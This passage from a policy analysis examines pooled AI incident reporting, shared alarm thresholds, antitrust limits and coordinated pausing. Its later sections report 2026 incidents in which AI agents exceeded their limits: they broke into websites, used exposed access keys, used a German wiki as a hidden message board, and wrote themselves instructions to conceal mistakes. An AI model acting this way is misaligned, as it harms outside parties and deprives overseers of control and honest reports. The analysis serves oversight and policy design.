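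Victims may also know whose agent attacked them. According to TechRadar, about half of the roughly 30 incidents disclosed between July and October affected an outside party. A short description can also identify the company. Anyone who followed the news in July would know which company was behind "agents broke into a site that hosts AI models".

Revisions can also reveal a developer's count. If one developer files late and the office changes a past quarter's total from 20 to 23, the three added incidents are that developer's.

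### The dominance rule

Statistical agencies have long had a similar problem with business data. If a town has only one steel mill, publishing the town's steel output reveals the mill's. Agencies often use a dominance rule, under which they withhold a figure if the n largest contributors supply more than k% of it. With n = 1 and k = 75, an agency would withhold any total of which one company supplied more than 75%. It may also have to withhold a second figure, because readers could otherwise find the missing one by subtracting the remaining figures from a row or column total.

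The rule suits steel output, because most readers want the total and each company's share is private. For incidents, the most important finding may be that one developer accounts for most of the total. Suppose the five developers have five severe incidents, four at E, and 20 minor ones spread across the pool. The rule would withhold the severe total, because E accounts for 80% of it, and publish the minor total.

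A rule that withholds totals with too few contributors would have hidden the 737 MAX's accident record if it had applied to aircraft accidents and counted manufacturers as contributors. Each aircraft type has one manufacturer, so an agency would have had to withhold the accident figures for every type. Readers would have seen only the worldwide totals, which improved between the two MAX crashes.

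The rule also works badly when incidents are rare, because a total of one always comes from a single developer. If the reporting threshold covers only the most serious tenth of incidents, the five developers would together average two a quarter. Under the 75% rule, the office would withhold the total in about 37% of normal quarters, usually because there was only one incident. SB 53 does not require a dominance rule, but officials who have to anonymise small numbers might well adopt one.

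### Publishing the highest concentration ratio

An office can publish evidence of a concentrated problem without publishing a name. It can do this with the concentration ratio, which in symbols is:

(x / X) ÷ (e / T)

Here x is the developer's number of incidents, X is the pool's number of incidents, e is the developer's exposure and T is the pool's exposure. The ratio also equals the developer's incident rate divided by the pool's rate. In the concentrated rise, developer E has a ratio of 4.2 and the other four developers each have 0.83.

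The office would publish the total and the highest ratio together. Using expected counts, the five-developer example gives these results:

| Situation | Total incidents | Highest concentration ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 20 | 1.0 |
| E's rate goes up fivefold | 24 | 4.2 |
| E's rate goes up fivefold while A's halves | 20 | 5.0 |
| All rates go up by half | 30 | 1.0 |

The ratio shows the problem at E even when an improvement at A keeps the total normal. Readers still need the total to see a rise that is spread across developers.

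Because counts vary by chance, the highest of several ratios will usually be above 1. In 8% of normal quarters, E has at least three incidents, which gives it a ratio of about 2.7 or more if the other developers have their usual counts. Very small developers could reach higher ratios with a single incident. The office could avoid publishing such noise by considering only developers that have crossed their own lines, which for E means at least five incidents. A published ratio would then usually indicate something worth investigating.

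### Whether the ratio would identify E

If the office published both shares, 21% of incidents on 5% of exposure, anyone with a rough idea of the developers' sizes could identify E. Publishing only the ratio reveals less, but it still rules out some developers, because a developer's ratio cannot exceed one divided by its share of exposure. It would reach that limit if it had every incident in the pool.

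| Developer | Highest possible ratio | Incidents needed for a ratio of 4.2 in a total of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | Impossible |
| B | 3.3 | Impossible |
| C | 6.7 | 15 |
| D | 10 | 10 |
| E | 20 | 5 |

A ratio of 4.2 therefore rules out the two largest developers and leaves three suspects. Competitors can narrow the list further. A knows that it had eight incidents, so if C had 15, only one would be left for B, D and E together. That is very unlikely, so A would suspect D or E.

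The ratio would also cast suspicion on C and D, which have done nothing wrong. They could clear themselves by publishing their own ratios of 0.83, and E's silence would then identify it. That might be good for E's customers, but the office can't promise E anonymity, only that it won't publish the name itself. Reporting a range, such as "above 3", would hide the exact figure but would still rule out A and leave B barely possible.

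Even when readers can't identify E, legislators can see from the ratio that one company's agents have incidents at about four times the pool's average rate, which may justify asking the office what it is doing about that company. Customers can ask each of their suppliers for its ratio.

### A trusted body that sees the names

The best arrangement is for one body to receive named reports and exposure figures, act on them, and publish the patterns. English hospital monitoring works partly this way, with each alarm going to the hospital trust concerned. A body for AI would also need to send names to each developer's regulators, who could require a response.

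Besides totals and ratios, the body could publish causes without naming developers. For example, it could report that "models in outsourced hacking tests reached the live internet although their instructions said they had no access." If someone had reported the first case, that notice would have given all four of Irregular's customers a reason to search their logs months earlier. Publishing causes would also serve GovAI's aim of sharing lessons across the industry. The US agencies' October guidance similarly calls for developers to publish incident details early where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA.

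The main weakness is that outsiders must trust the body to act. The FAA had an alarming estimate for the 737 MAX after the first crash and let the aircraft keep flying. An AI incident office could know about E and do nothing, while the public saw only a ratio.

A fixed rule for publishing names would limit that discretion. For example, the office could name any developer that crosses its own line in two quarters of the same year. If E's rate rose fivefold and stayed there, the office would name E within a year about 77% of the time. If E's rate had not changed, the office would wrongly name it about once in 12,500 years. These figures assume that incidents are independent. A single fault that caused several incidents in each of two quarters could lead the office to name a developer unfairly, so it should investigate before it publishes a name.

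### Competition law

The Sherman Act in the US and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit agreements between companies that restrict competition. Exchanging sensitive information can break these rules, particularly if the information is recent, detailed and shared among only a few rivals.

Incident counts alone are unlikely to help companies fix prices. Agent-hours are more sensitive, because they can reveal how fast a rival's sales are growing and how much computing capacity it is using. A per-unit trigger needs both incident counts and agent-hours. Developers would run a greater legal risk by sending each other their agent-hours every quarter than by sending them to an independent office that returned only totals.

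American companies used to have a clearer standard. In 1996 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said they would not normally challenge healthcare providers for exchanging price and cost data if they met certain conditions. A third party had to collect the data, and it had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic had to draw on at least five providers, with none contributing more than 25%. Companies in other industries also used these conditions as a guide, but the agencies withdrew them in 2023.

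The five invented developers would have failed that test, because developer A has 40% of the exposure and a third of the incidents in the concentrated rise. The 25% limit is a dominance rule, so a pool with one very large developer would have had trouble publishing any figure under it. The three-month delay would also have made the figures less useful as a warning.

Reporting to a government office raises fewer problems, because a company that files a legally required report is not making an agreement with its rivals. The office must still avoid sharing one developer's figures with another.

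Private bodies need more safeguards. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, and the Forum built legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The first participants were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Participants may share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum reports that the sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies.

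The agreement does not list incident counts or hours of use among the things members share, so it would probably need new terms to support a pooled trigger. The Forum is also an awkward choice for the trusted body, because its members are the companies it would have to monitor.

Lawmakers could reduce the legal uncertainty with a narrow antitrust exemption. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 included one for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. An equivalent for AI could cover incident counts and exposure figures that companies send to an independent body for safety purposes, but not agreements among the companies to pause work.

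## Gaming and free-riding under shared triggers

An incident office relies on the companies it monitors for almost every number it uses, including incidents, agent-hours and who owns what. A company close to its threshold can therefore stay under it by changing those numbers instead of making its agents safer.

### Padding the hours

A per-unit trigger of 0.3 incidents per million agent-hours fires at 30 incidents when the five invented developers run 100 million hours in total. If developer A adds 40 million hours of harmless activity, such as agents waiting for files to arrive, the trigger fires only at 42. The rise spread across developers still produces 30 incidents on average, so the chance of an alarm falls from 52% to 2.2%.

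Padding also weakens per-developer lines, because the office sets them from each developer's exposure. E can double its expected count on paper with only five million extra hours, which moves its line from five to seven and cuts the chance of detecting its fivefold rise from 56% to 24%. Padding has no effect on a plain pooled count, which ignores hours.

The office can respond by counting only hours in which an agent had the means to cause an incident, such as internet access, passwords or the power to make payments. It can check those hours against records that are hard to inflate, such as customers' bills, but internal testing produces no bills. It can also refuse to raise any line until it has verified the growth, but this is hard on a company whose growth is real. If A's use doubled and its line stayed at 17, A would cross it in 43% of quarters even with nothing wrong.

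### Splitting and merging companies

If E divides itself into two equal firms, each expects 2.5 incidents a quarter after the fivefold rise. If the office leaves the line at five for both, at least one firm crosses it in only 21% of quarters, compared with 56% for the undivided company. Resetting the lines to four, which suits firms of that size, raises the figure to 43%. With five equal firms and lines of three, the figure would be 34%.

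Treating firms under common control as one developer restores the 56%, but it makes it easier to hide a rise in incidents through a merger. If A buys E, the merged company normally averages nine incidents a quarter and has a threshold of 19. If incidents in E's old business then rise fivefold, the average rises to 13, and the company reaches the threshold in just 7% of quarters. The office therefore needs to test each large product line as well as the whole company, and each extra test uses up some of the false-alarm allowance.

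### Relabelling, delay and not looking

If E files two of every five incidents as near misses or technical faults, its expected count after the fivefold rise is three instead of five, and it crosses its line in 18% of quarters. A large developer can lower the pooled total in the same way. If A leaves out half of its incidents during the spread rise, the expected total falls from 30 to 24 and the chance of an alarm drops from 52% to 13%.

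Relabelling an incident is not always dishonest, because the field has not agreed on the labels. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI called this a "misalignment", according to Collins (2026), *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. The company also said the episode was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and would not have belonged in a report about that breach, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Agents Hijacked A German Website Months Before Hugging Face Breach*. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that a spokesperson later said the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. On 16 September OpenAI published its own voluntary standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on behaviour from the previous six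 months.

A rule that counts what an agent did is harder to game than one that depends on why it did it. In *Deviant Machines*, a study of 18 incidents from 2026, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) rated their confidence in what an agent did separately from their confidence in why. They point out that Anthropic's explanation of its own break-ins changed between July and September, but nobody doubted that its models had carried them out. They also classified every incident independently and recorded their decisions before settling disagreements. An office could have two reviewers do this with a sample of each developer's reports, including those filed as near misses.

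A company can spread a bad quarter's incidents over later, better quarters by delaying some of its reports. If E has eight incidents, then three, then one, it can file four each quarter and never reach its threshold of five. Dating incidents by when they happened exposes the first quarter, but only after E has filed everything. A CUSUM, the running score that carries excess incidents forward, would catch the problem sooner. With the settings used earlier for E, it would reach 2 after the first four reports and 4 after the next four, setting off the alarm in the second quarter.

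Not looking is the hardest of these to catch, since it requires no false statement. If E finds only a fifth of its incidents, it still reports an average of one a quarter after its fivefold rise, as it would have in normal times with a thorough search. The trigger gives companies a reason not to look, because every incident a company finds moves it closer to its threshold. After the break-ins at Anthropic, a critic named Chiodo told reporters, "It seems like they weren't even looking." According to CTech, Anthropic replied that it monitored the tests in real time but, because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, had not set up the monitoring for that scenario. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a case at OpenAI in which instances of a model wrote themselves instructions to conceal mistakes. A monitor that covered 20% of the samples caught it six weeks later.

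An auditor can measure how well a company searches by planting staged incidents in its logs. If the company finds eight out of 20, its search probably catches about 40% of real incidents, and the office can multiply the company's reported count by 2.5. With only 20 planted cases, the true rate could be from about 20% to 64%, so the correction is rough. The staged incidents also have to resemble the real ones, which is difficult when the real ones are a new kind.

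### The four triggers compared

The table shows the chance of an alarm in a single quarter for the five invented developers. The per-unit trigger is the pool-wide rate of 0.3 per million agent-hours.

| Trigger | Nothing has changed | Concentrated rise | Spread rise | Main weakness | Best counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled count | 2.2% | 13% | 52% | Hides small developers; if A omits half its incidents, detection of the spread rise falls to 13% | Audits of the largest developers' logs |
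| Per-unit | 2.2% | 13% | 52% | Padding by 40 million hours cuts detection of the spread rise to 2.2% | Counting only hours in which an incident could happen |
| Per-developer | 1.9% | 57% | 24% | If E splits in two, the chance of catching its rise falls to 21% | Counting firms under common control together, and large products separately |
| Mixed | At most 1.7% | At least 56% | At least 38% | The same tricks work on each of its tests, though a company may have to beat two at once | All of the above |

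### One penalty for everyone

When a pooled trigger makes every developer pause, a developer that cuts back on precautions keeps everything it saves but bears only its own share of the losses from the pause.

Suppose a pause costs the five developers $100 million, divided in proportion to their agent-hours, so that E loses $5 million. E's fivefold rise increases the chance of a pause by about 11 percentage points. On average, this costs E about $0.55 million a quarter and the other four about $10.4 million. E gains if cutting care saves it more than $0.55 million a quarter. If E had its own threshold of five and had to pause alone, the same cut would cost it about $2.8 million a quarter on average.

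Economists call this free riding. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied it in groups whose members cannot see one another's effort, only what the group produces. Suppose five partners share their income equally, and an extra hour's work by one of them brings in $100. That partner receives $20, so they will work the extra hour only if they value that time at less than $20.

Unequal shares do not solve the problem. Border (2004), in lecture notes also called *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof that no rule for dividing the whole income, and nothing but the income, can make everyone put in the efficient amount of effort:

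1. Nobody can tell who slacked, so when income falls the rule has to cut everyone's pay, by enough to deter each member.
2. At the efficient level of effort, what a member saves by slacking a little is about equal to the income the group loses.
3. With five members, total pay would therefore have to fall by about five times the lost income.
4. But total pay equals total income, so it falls only by the lost income.

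The way to prevent free-riding is to drop the requirement that the partners' payments add up to the group's income. Suppose full effort costs each of the five partners $50 and together they then bring in $400. A contract could pay each of them $60 if income reaches $400 and nothing if it falls short. Anyone who slacks saves at most $50 and loses $60. An outsider keeps the remaining $100, or all the income if the group misses the target. Holmstrom saw running such a scheme as a new role for the owner of a firm.

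The contract has two drawbacks. First, a partner who expects someone else to slack has no reason to work, because the group will miss its target anyway, so everyone can end up slacking. Second, *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that schemes of this kind do not generally produce the best effort when members dislike risk. A member can do everything right and still lose all their pay because a colleague fails, or because of bad luck if income depends on chance.

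### Segerson's tax on total pollution

Pollution from farms poses the same problem. A regulator can measure the chemicals in a river but can't trace them to individual fields. Segerson (1988), in *Uncertainty and incentives for nonpoint pollution control*, proposed that each farm pay according to the total. In Segerson's 1985 working paper, farm i pays

t(i) × (X − X*) + k(i) if total pollution X is above the target X*, and

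t(i) × (X − X*) otherwise.

Here t(i) is a tax rate and k(i) is a fixed penalty, and both can differ between farms. When pollution is below the target, the tax becomes a subsidy. A regulator may use the tax, the penalty or both.

The tax removes free riding if each farm's rate equals the full harm done by one more unit of pollution. Splitting that harm among the farms would bring free riding back. The rate t(i) must equal farm i's cost of a little more prevention divided by the expected fall in total pollution that results, both measured at the level of prevention that is best for society.

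Suppose every incident at the five developers does $1 million of harm and the target is 20 incidents a quarter. E is considering a safeguard that costs $3 million a quarter and prevents four incidents. If the developers split the bill for harm equally, the safeguard saves E $0.8 million, so E doesn't buy it. Under Segerson's tax, it saves E $4 million, so E buys it.

The developers' total payments do not equal the extra harm, and Holmstrom's argument requires this imbalance. If E skipped the safeguard and the total came to 24 incidents, each of the five developers would pay $4 million, making $20 million in payments for $4 million of extra harm. A would pay as much as E for incidents in which A had no part. In a lucky quarter with 15 incidents, the office would owe the developers $25 million in total. Segerson suggested limiting such payouts by combining a low tax rate with a fixed penalty.

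A penalty used alone has to be large for small developers. To outweigh a saving, it must exceed the saving divided by the increase in the chance of an alarm. E's fivefold rise increases that chance by 11 percentage points, so outweighing a $3 million saving would take a penalty of about $27 million. If A's rate doubled, the chance would increase by about 36 points, and a penalty of about $8 million would outweigh the same saving. Fining the smallest company most for the same event would be hard to defend politically. Segerson herself warned that different rates for different polluters could run into laws against distortionary taxes.

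The regulator also needs to know what prevention costs, how much harm pollution does and how each polluter affects the total. For AI incidents, there is no agreed price for even a single event.

### Laboratory tests

Economists have tested these schemes in experiments where people play for money. In Spraggon (2007), *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions*, six participants each chose a number. Higher numbers paid the chooser more but counted as more pollution. In a group of equal players with no tax, each would do best by choosing 100, for a total of 600. The tax charged each player 0.3 for every unit by which the group's total exceeded a target of 150, and paid each player 0.3 for every unit below it. This made 25 the best choice for each player.

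| Group | No information about others | Group size known | Everything known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 151 | 175 | 158 |
| Unequal players | 197 | 175 | 170 |

On average, the groups made at least 90% of the cut that Spraggon wanted, but unequal groups did somewhat worse, and individuals often strayed from their best choice. If everyone in an unequal group chose 25, the group would reach the target of 150 exactly but get only 88.9% of the possible benefit, because the wrong players would be making the cuts.

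*Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards* (Spraggon, 1998) tested four such contracts in an earlier experiment. They could bring the group's total into line, but none made each individual comply, and participants who chose correctly could still face heavy fines. This is a serious objection to penalising every AI developer for the pool's total, since careful developers would have reason to fight the scheme.

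The subsidy is the riskier half of the tax. *Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments* compared several schemes among participants who also suffered from the pollution. A tax on total pollution worked very well and a group fine fairly well, but a tax combined with a subsidy left people worse off than no regulation. This may be because a group collects the most money by cutting pollution far below the target. In *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2008), pollution came close to the best level when participants could not communicate and fell considerably below it when they could.

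The experimenters always knew the true total, but an AI incident office would have to get it from the companies that pay the tax. Under the example's $1 million rate, each unreported incident would save the five developers a combined $5 million. Companies that talk to each other could agree to underreport incidents, which would cost them much less than preventing them.

### Salmon in the pollock nets

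Fisheries have used shared limits. *Regulation of fisheries bycatch with common-pool output quotas* (Abbott and Wilen, 2009) describes a common quota, under which regulators limit the fleet's total catch of both the target species and bycatch, the fish that boats catch by accident while pursuing another species. Regulators close the season when the fleet reaches either limit.

Under a fleet-wide bycatch cap, a boat that leaves a rich fishing ground to avoid bycatch pays the whole cost of moving. In a fleet of 100 boats, it gets roughly a hundredth of the benefit, because the bycatch it avoids makes everyone's season slightly longer. It does better to fish fast before the cap closes the season. *Bycatch Quotas, Risk Pools, and Cooperation in the Pacific Whiting Fishery* cites earlier research showing that fleet-wide caps can set off such a race, which can raise the bycatch rate and reduce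 the catch of the species the boats want. The cap still limits total bycatch, but it encourages each boat to do the opposite of what regulators intend.

Boats fishing for pollock in the Bering Sea also catch Chinook salmon. After a record salmon bycatch in 2007, the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Chinook Salmon Bycatch Management in the Bering Sea Pollock Fishery* (2010) kept a limit on the fleet's total and added a performance standard and incentive plans written by the industry, starting with the 2011 season. Under one plan, each vessel pays into a fund in proportion to its pollock catch and gets money back according to how well it avoided salmon compared with the others. According to PSMFC's *Chinook Salmon Economic Data Report Program*, the industry can also penalise vessels that exceed a limit set for their part of the fleet. The aim is to reduce bycatch even when the fleet is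 far below the overall cap and the shared limit gives nobody a reason to be careful.

The salmon bycatch measures are close to a mixed trigger, with individual incentives below a shared limit. The fishery council and others wanted to know whether the incentives worked, so *Evaluating the efficacy of salmon bycatch measures using fishery-dependent data* compared each vessel's bycatch in the first three years with earlier years. Fleet totals alone would not have been enough, because the number of salmon that boats encounter varies from year to year.

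AI developers could set up a similar fund, paying in based on their agent-hours and receiving more if their incident rates were lower. A developer that became less careful would then lose money to its rivals. But a developer would also gain money by hiding incidents, and hidden log entries are harder for inspectors to detect than salmon hidden in a catch.

### Coordinated pausing

The strictest shared trigger fires on one developer's result and stops everyone. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed such a scheme for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to make biological weapons:

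1. Developers test their most advanced models.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. Someone notifies the other developers, who do the same for their own similar models.
4. The developer investigates the failure and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

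Alaga and Schuett did not define "similar" or say what counts as failing, though they wanted a very high threshold because a pause is disruptive. False failures are another reason for a high threshold. If five developers each run one test a quarter with a 1% chance of a false failure, at least one fails by mistake in 4.9% of quarters. With ten such tests each, that rises to 39% of quarters, and all five would pause unnecessarily more than once a year on average.

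In June 2026 Anthropic argued for a joint pause, triggered when AI systems begin to improve themselves faster than society can manage. The pause would need several well-funded developers, rules for starting and ending it, an overseer and a way for each company to verify that the others had stopped. None of this existed, and no other developer had signed up, when The Next Web published *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Anthropic argued against pausing alone because of free-riding, since the company that stops loses ground and the least careful competitor takes the lead. Companies do sometimes pause alone after incidents, and by late September OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July, according to *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026).

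American competition law is a large obstacle. Courts normally condemn agreements between rivals to limit output without considering the reasons, and a joint pause looks like such an agreement. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, went through the versions that Alaga and Schuett described:

| Version | What makes developers stop | Legal risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
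| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because each company decides for itself |
| Joint agreement | A commitment to rivals | High |
| Shared auditor | Each company's own contract with the auditor | More defensible, but one company's failed test still halts another's work |

To work, an agreement needs commitments, notification, checks and consequences for cheating, but Felstead points out that the same features would help a plaintiff prove that it restricts competition. Safety might not be a defence, since the Supreme Court rejected that argument when engineers used it to justify a ban on competitive bidding. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently, given the size of the risks, but a company's lawyers would have to weigh the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. New guidance from the competition authorities would help. A law ordering developers to stop at set thresholds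 would largely remove the problem, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy, though Felstead sees no sign that one is close.

### Who would report

A shared pause depends on companies reporting events that will halt their own work and their rivals'. In the earlier example, E loses $5 million if it reports and the pause takes effect. If it keeps quiet, it loses the $5 million plus any fine, but only if someone finds out. With a fine of $1 million, the maximum per violation under California's SB 53, silence is cheaper unless the chance of discovery is above 83%. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the fine has to exceed $20 million to make reporting cheaper.

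A developer that has already decided to stop would much rather have its competitors stop too, so it would lose less by reporting under a joint scheme than by pausing alone. But a joint scheme also creates a motive for unnecessary reports. In the example, a pause costs A $40 million and E $5 million, and a company that is behind might welcome a chance to catch up. An independent evaluator would therefore have to confirm each failure before anyone else stopped.

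Alaga and Schuett's scheme would rely on goodwill unless developers accepted some kind of monitoring. They suggested protecting employees who reveal that a company skipped its tests, giving an outside body the right to see documents and interview staff, and having one auditor test several companies' models. All of these let people who lose less from a pause decide whether to report.

### What outsiders found in 2026

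Outsiders discovered many of the year's incidents, including some that the developers had not made public. In late August, researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd found nearly 15,000 edits on the German wiki while searching the internet for signs of stray AI agents. Reuters, as summarised by NDTV Profit, reported that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks and that some employees, including lawyers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one. The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing* states that OpenAI chose not to disclose the case until Reuters reported it.

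More cases followed within days. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes agents that searched the web for exposed access keys and used them to download public crime statistics from an FBI site. Others made close to 30 edits to a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, leaving links to help one another. On text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. OpenAI told ITPro that it was reviewing its agents' activity in order of severity and had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face breach. The company therefore had a reason to give these cases lower priority, but a pool meant to count every unauthorised action would still have missed all of them.

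Transluce, an independent research organisation, found in public records of web requests that agents given ordinary data-collection tasks had tried to exploit data providers' websites three times between 25 May and 21 June (Lemieux and Abouzeid). None of the attempts succeeded. Two matched the OpenAI agents' targets, methods and timing. Signs of the same pattern went back to 6 March, four months before the Hugging Face breach.

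Government testers provided the one record with a denominator. For the 19 events in the UK AI Security Institute's July test, Lemieux and Abouzeid give the number of runs each model made:

| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 2 | 0.06 |

Mythos 5 took about seven times as many unsanctioned actions per run. All 19 happened in ten of the 122 runs, and because they were clustered, the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

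GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, government evaluators and the firms that the companies' agents had breached, even though several jurisdictions already required reports. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has limits and that the law should guarantee the public hears about the next incident, whichever company it comes from. The backlog may be large. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios report that Parekh quotes, though many may prove harmless.

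An office could use outside discoveries to estimate how many incidents everyone has missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose a developer reports ten incidents, outsiders independently find six, and three are on both lists. The developer found half of the outsiders' incidents, so it probably found about half of all its incidents, which puts the total near 20. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same conspicuous cases. Outsiders in 2026 found traces on public websites and had no way to search the companies' internal systems.
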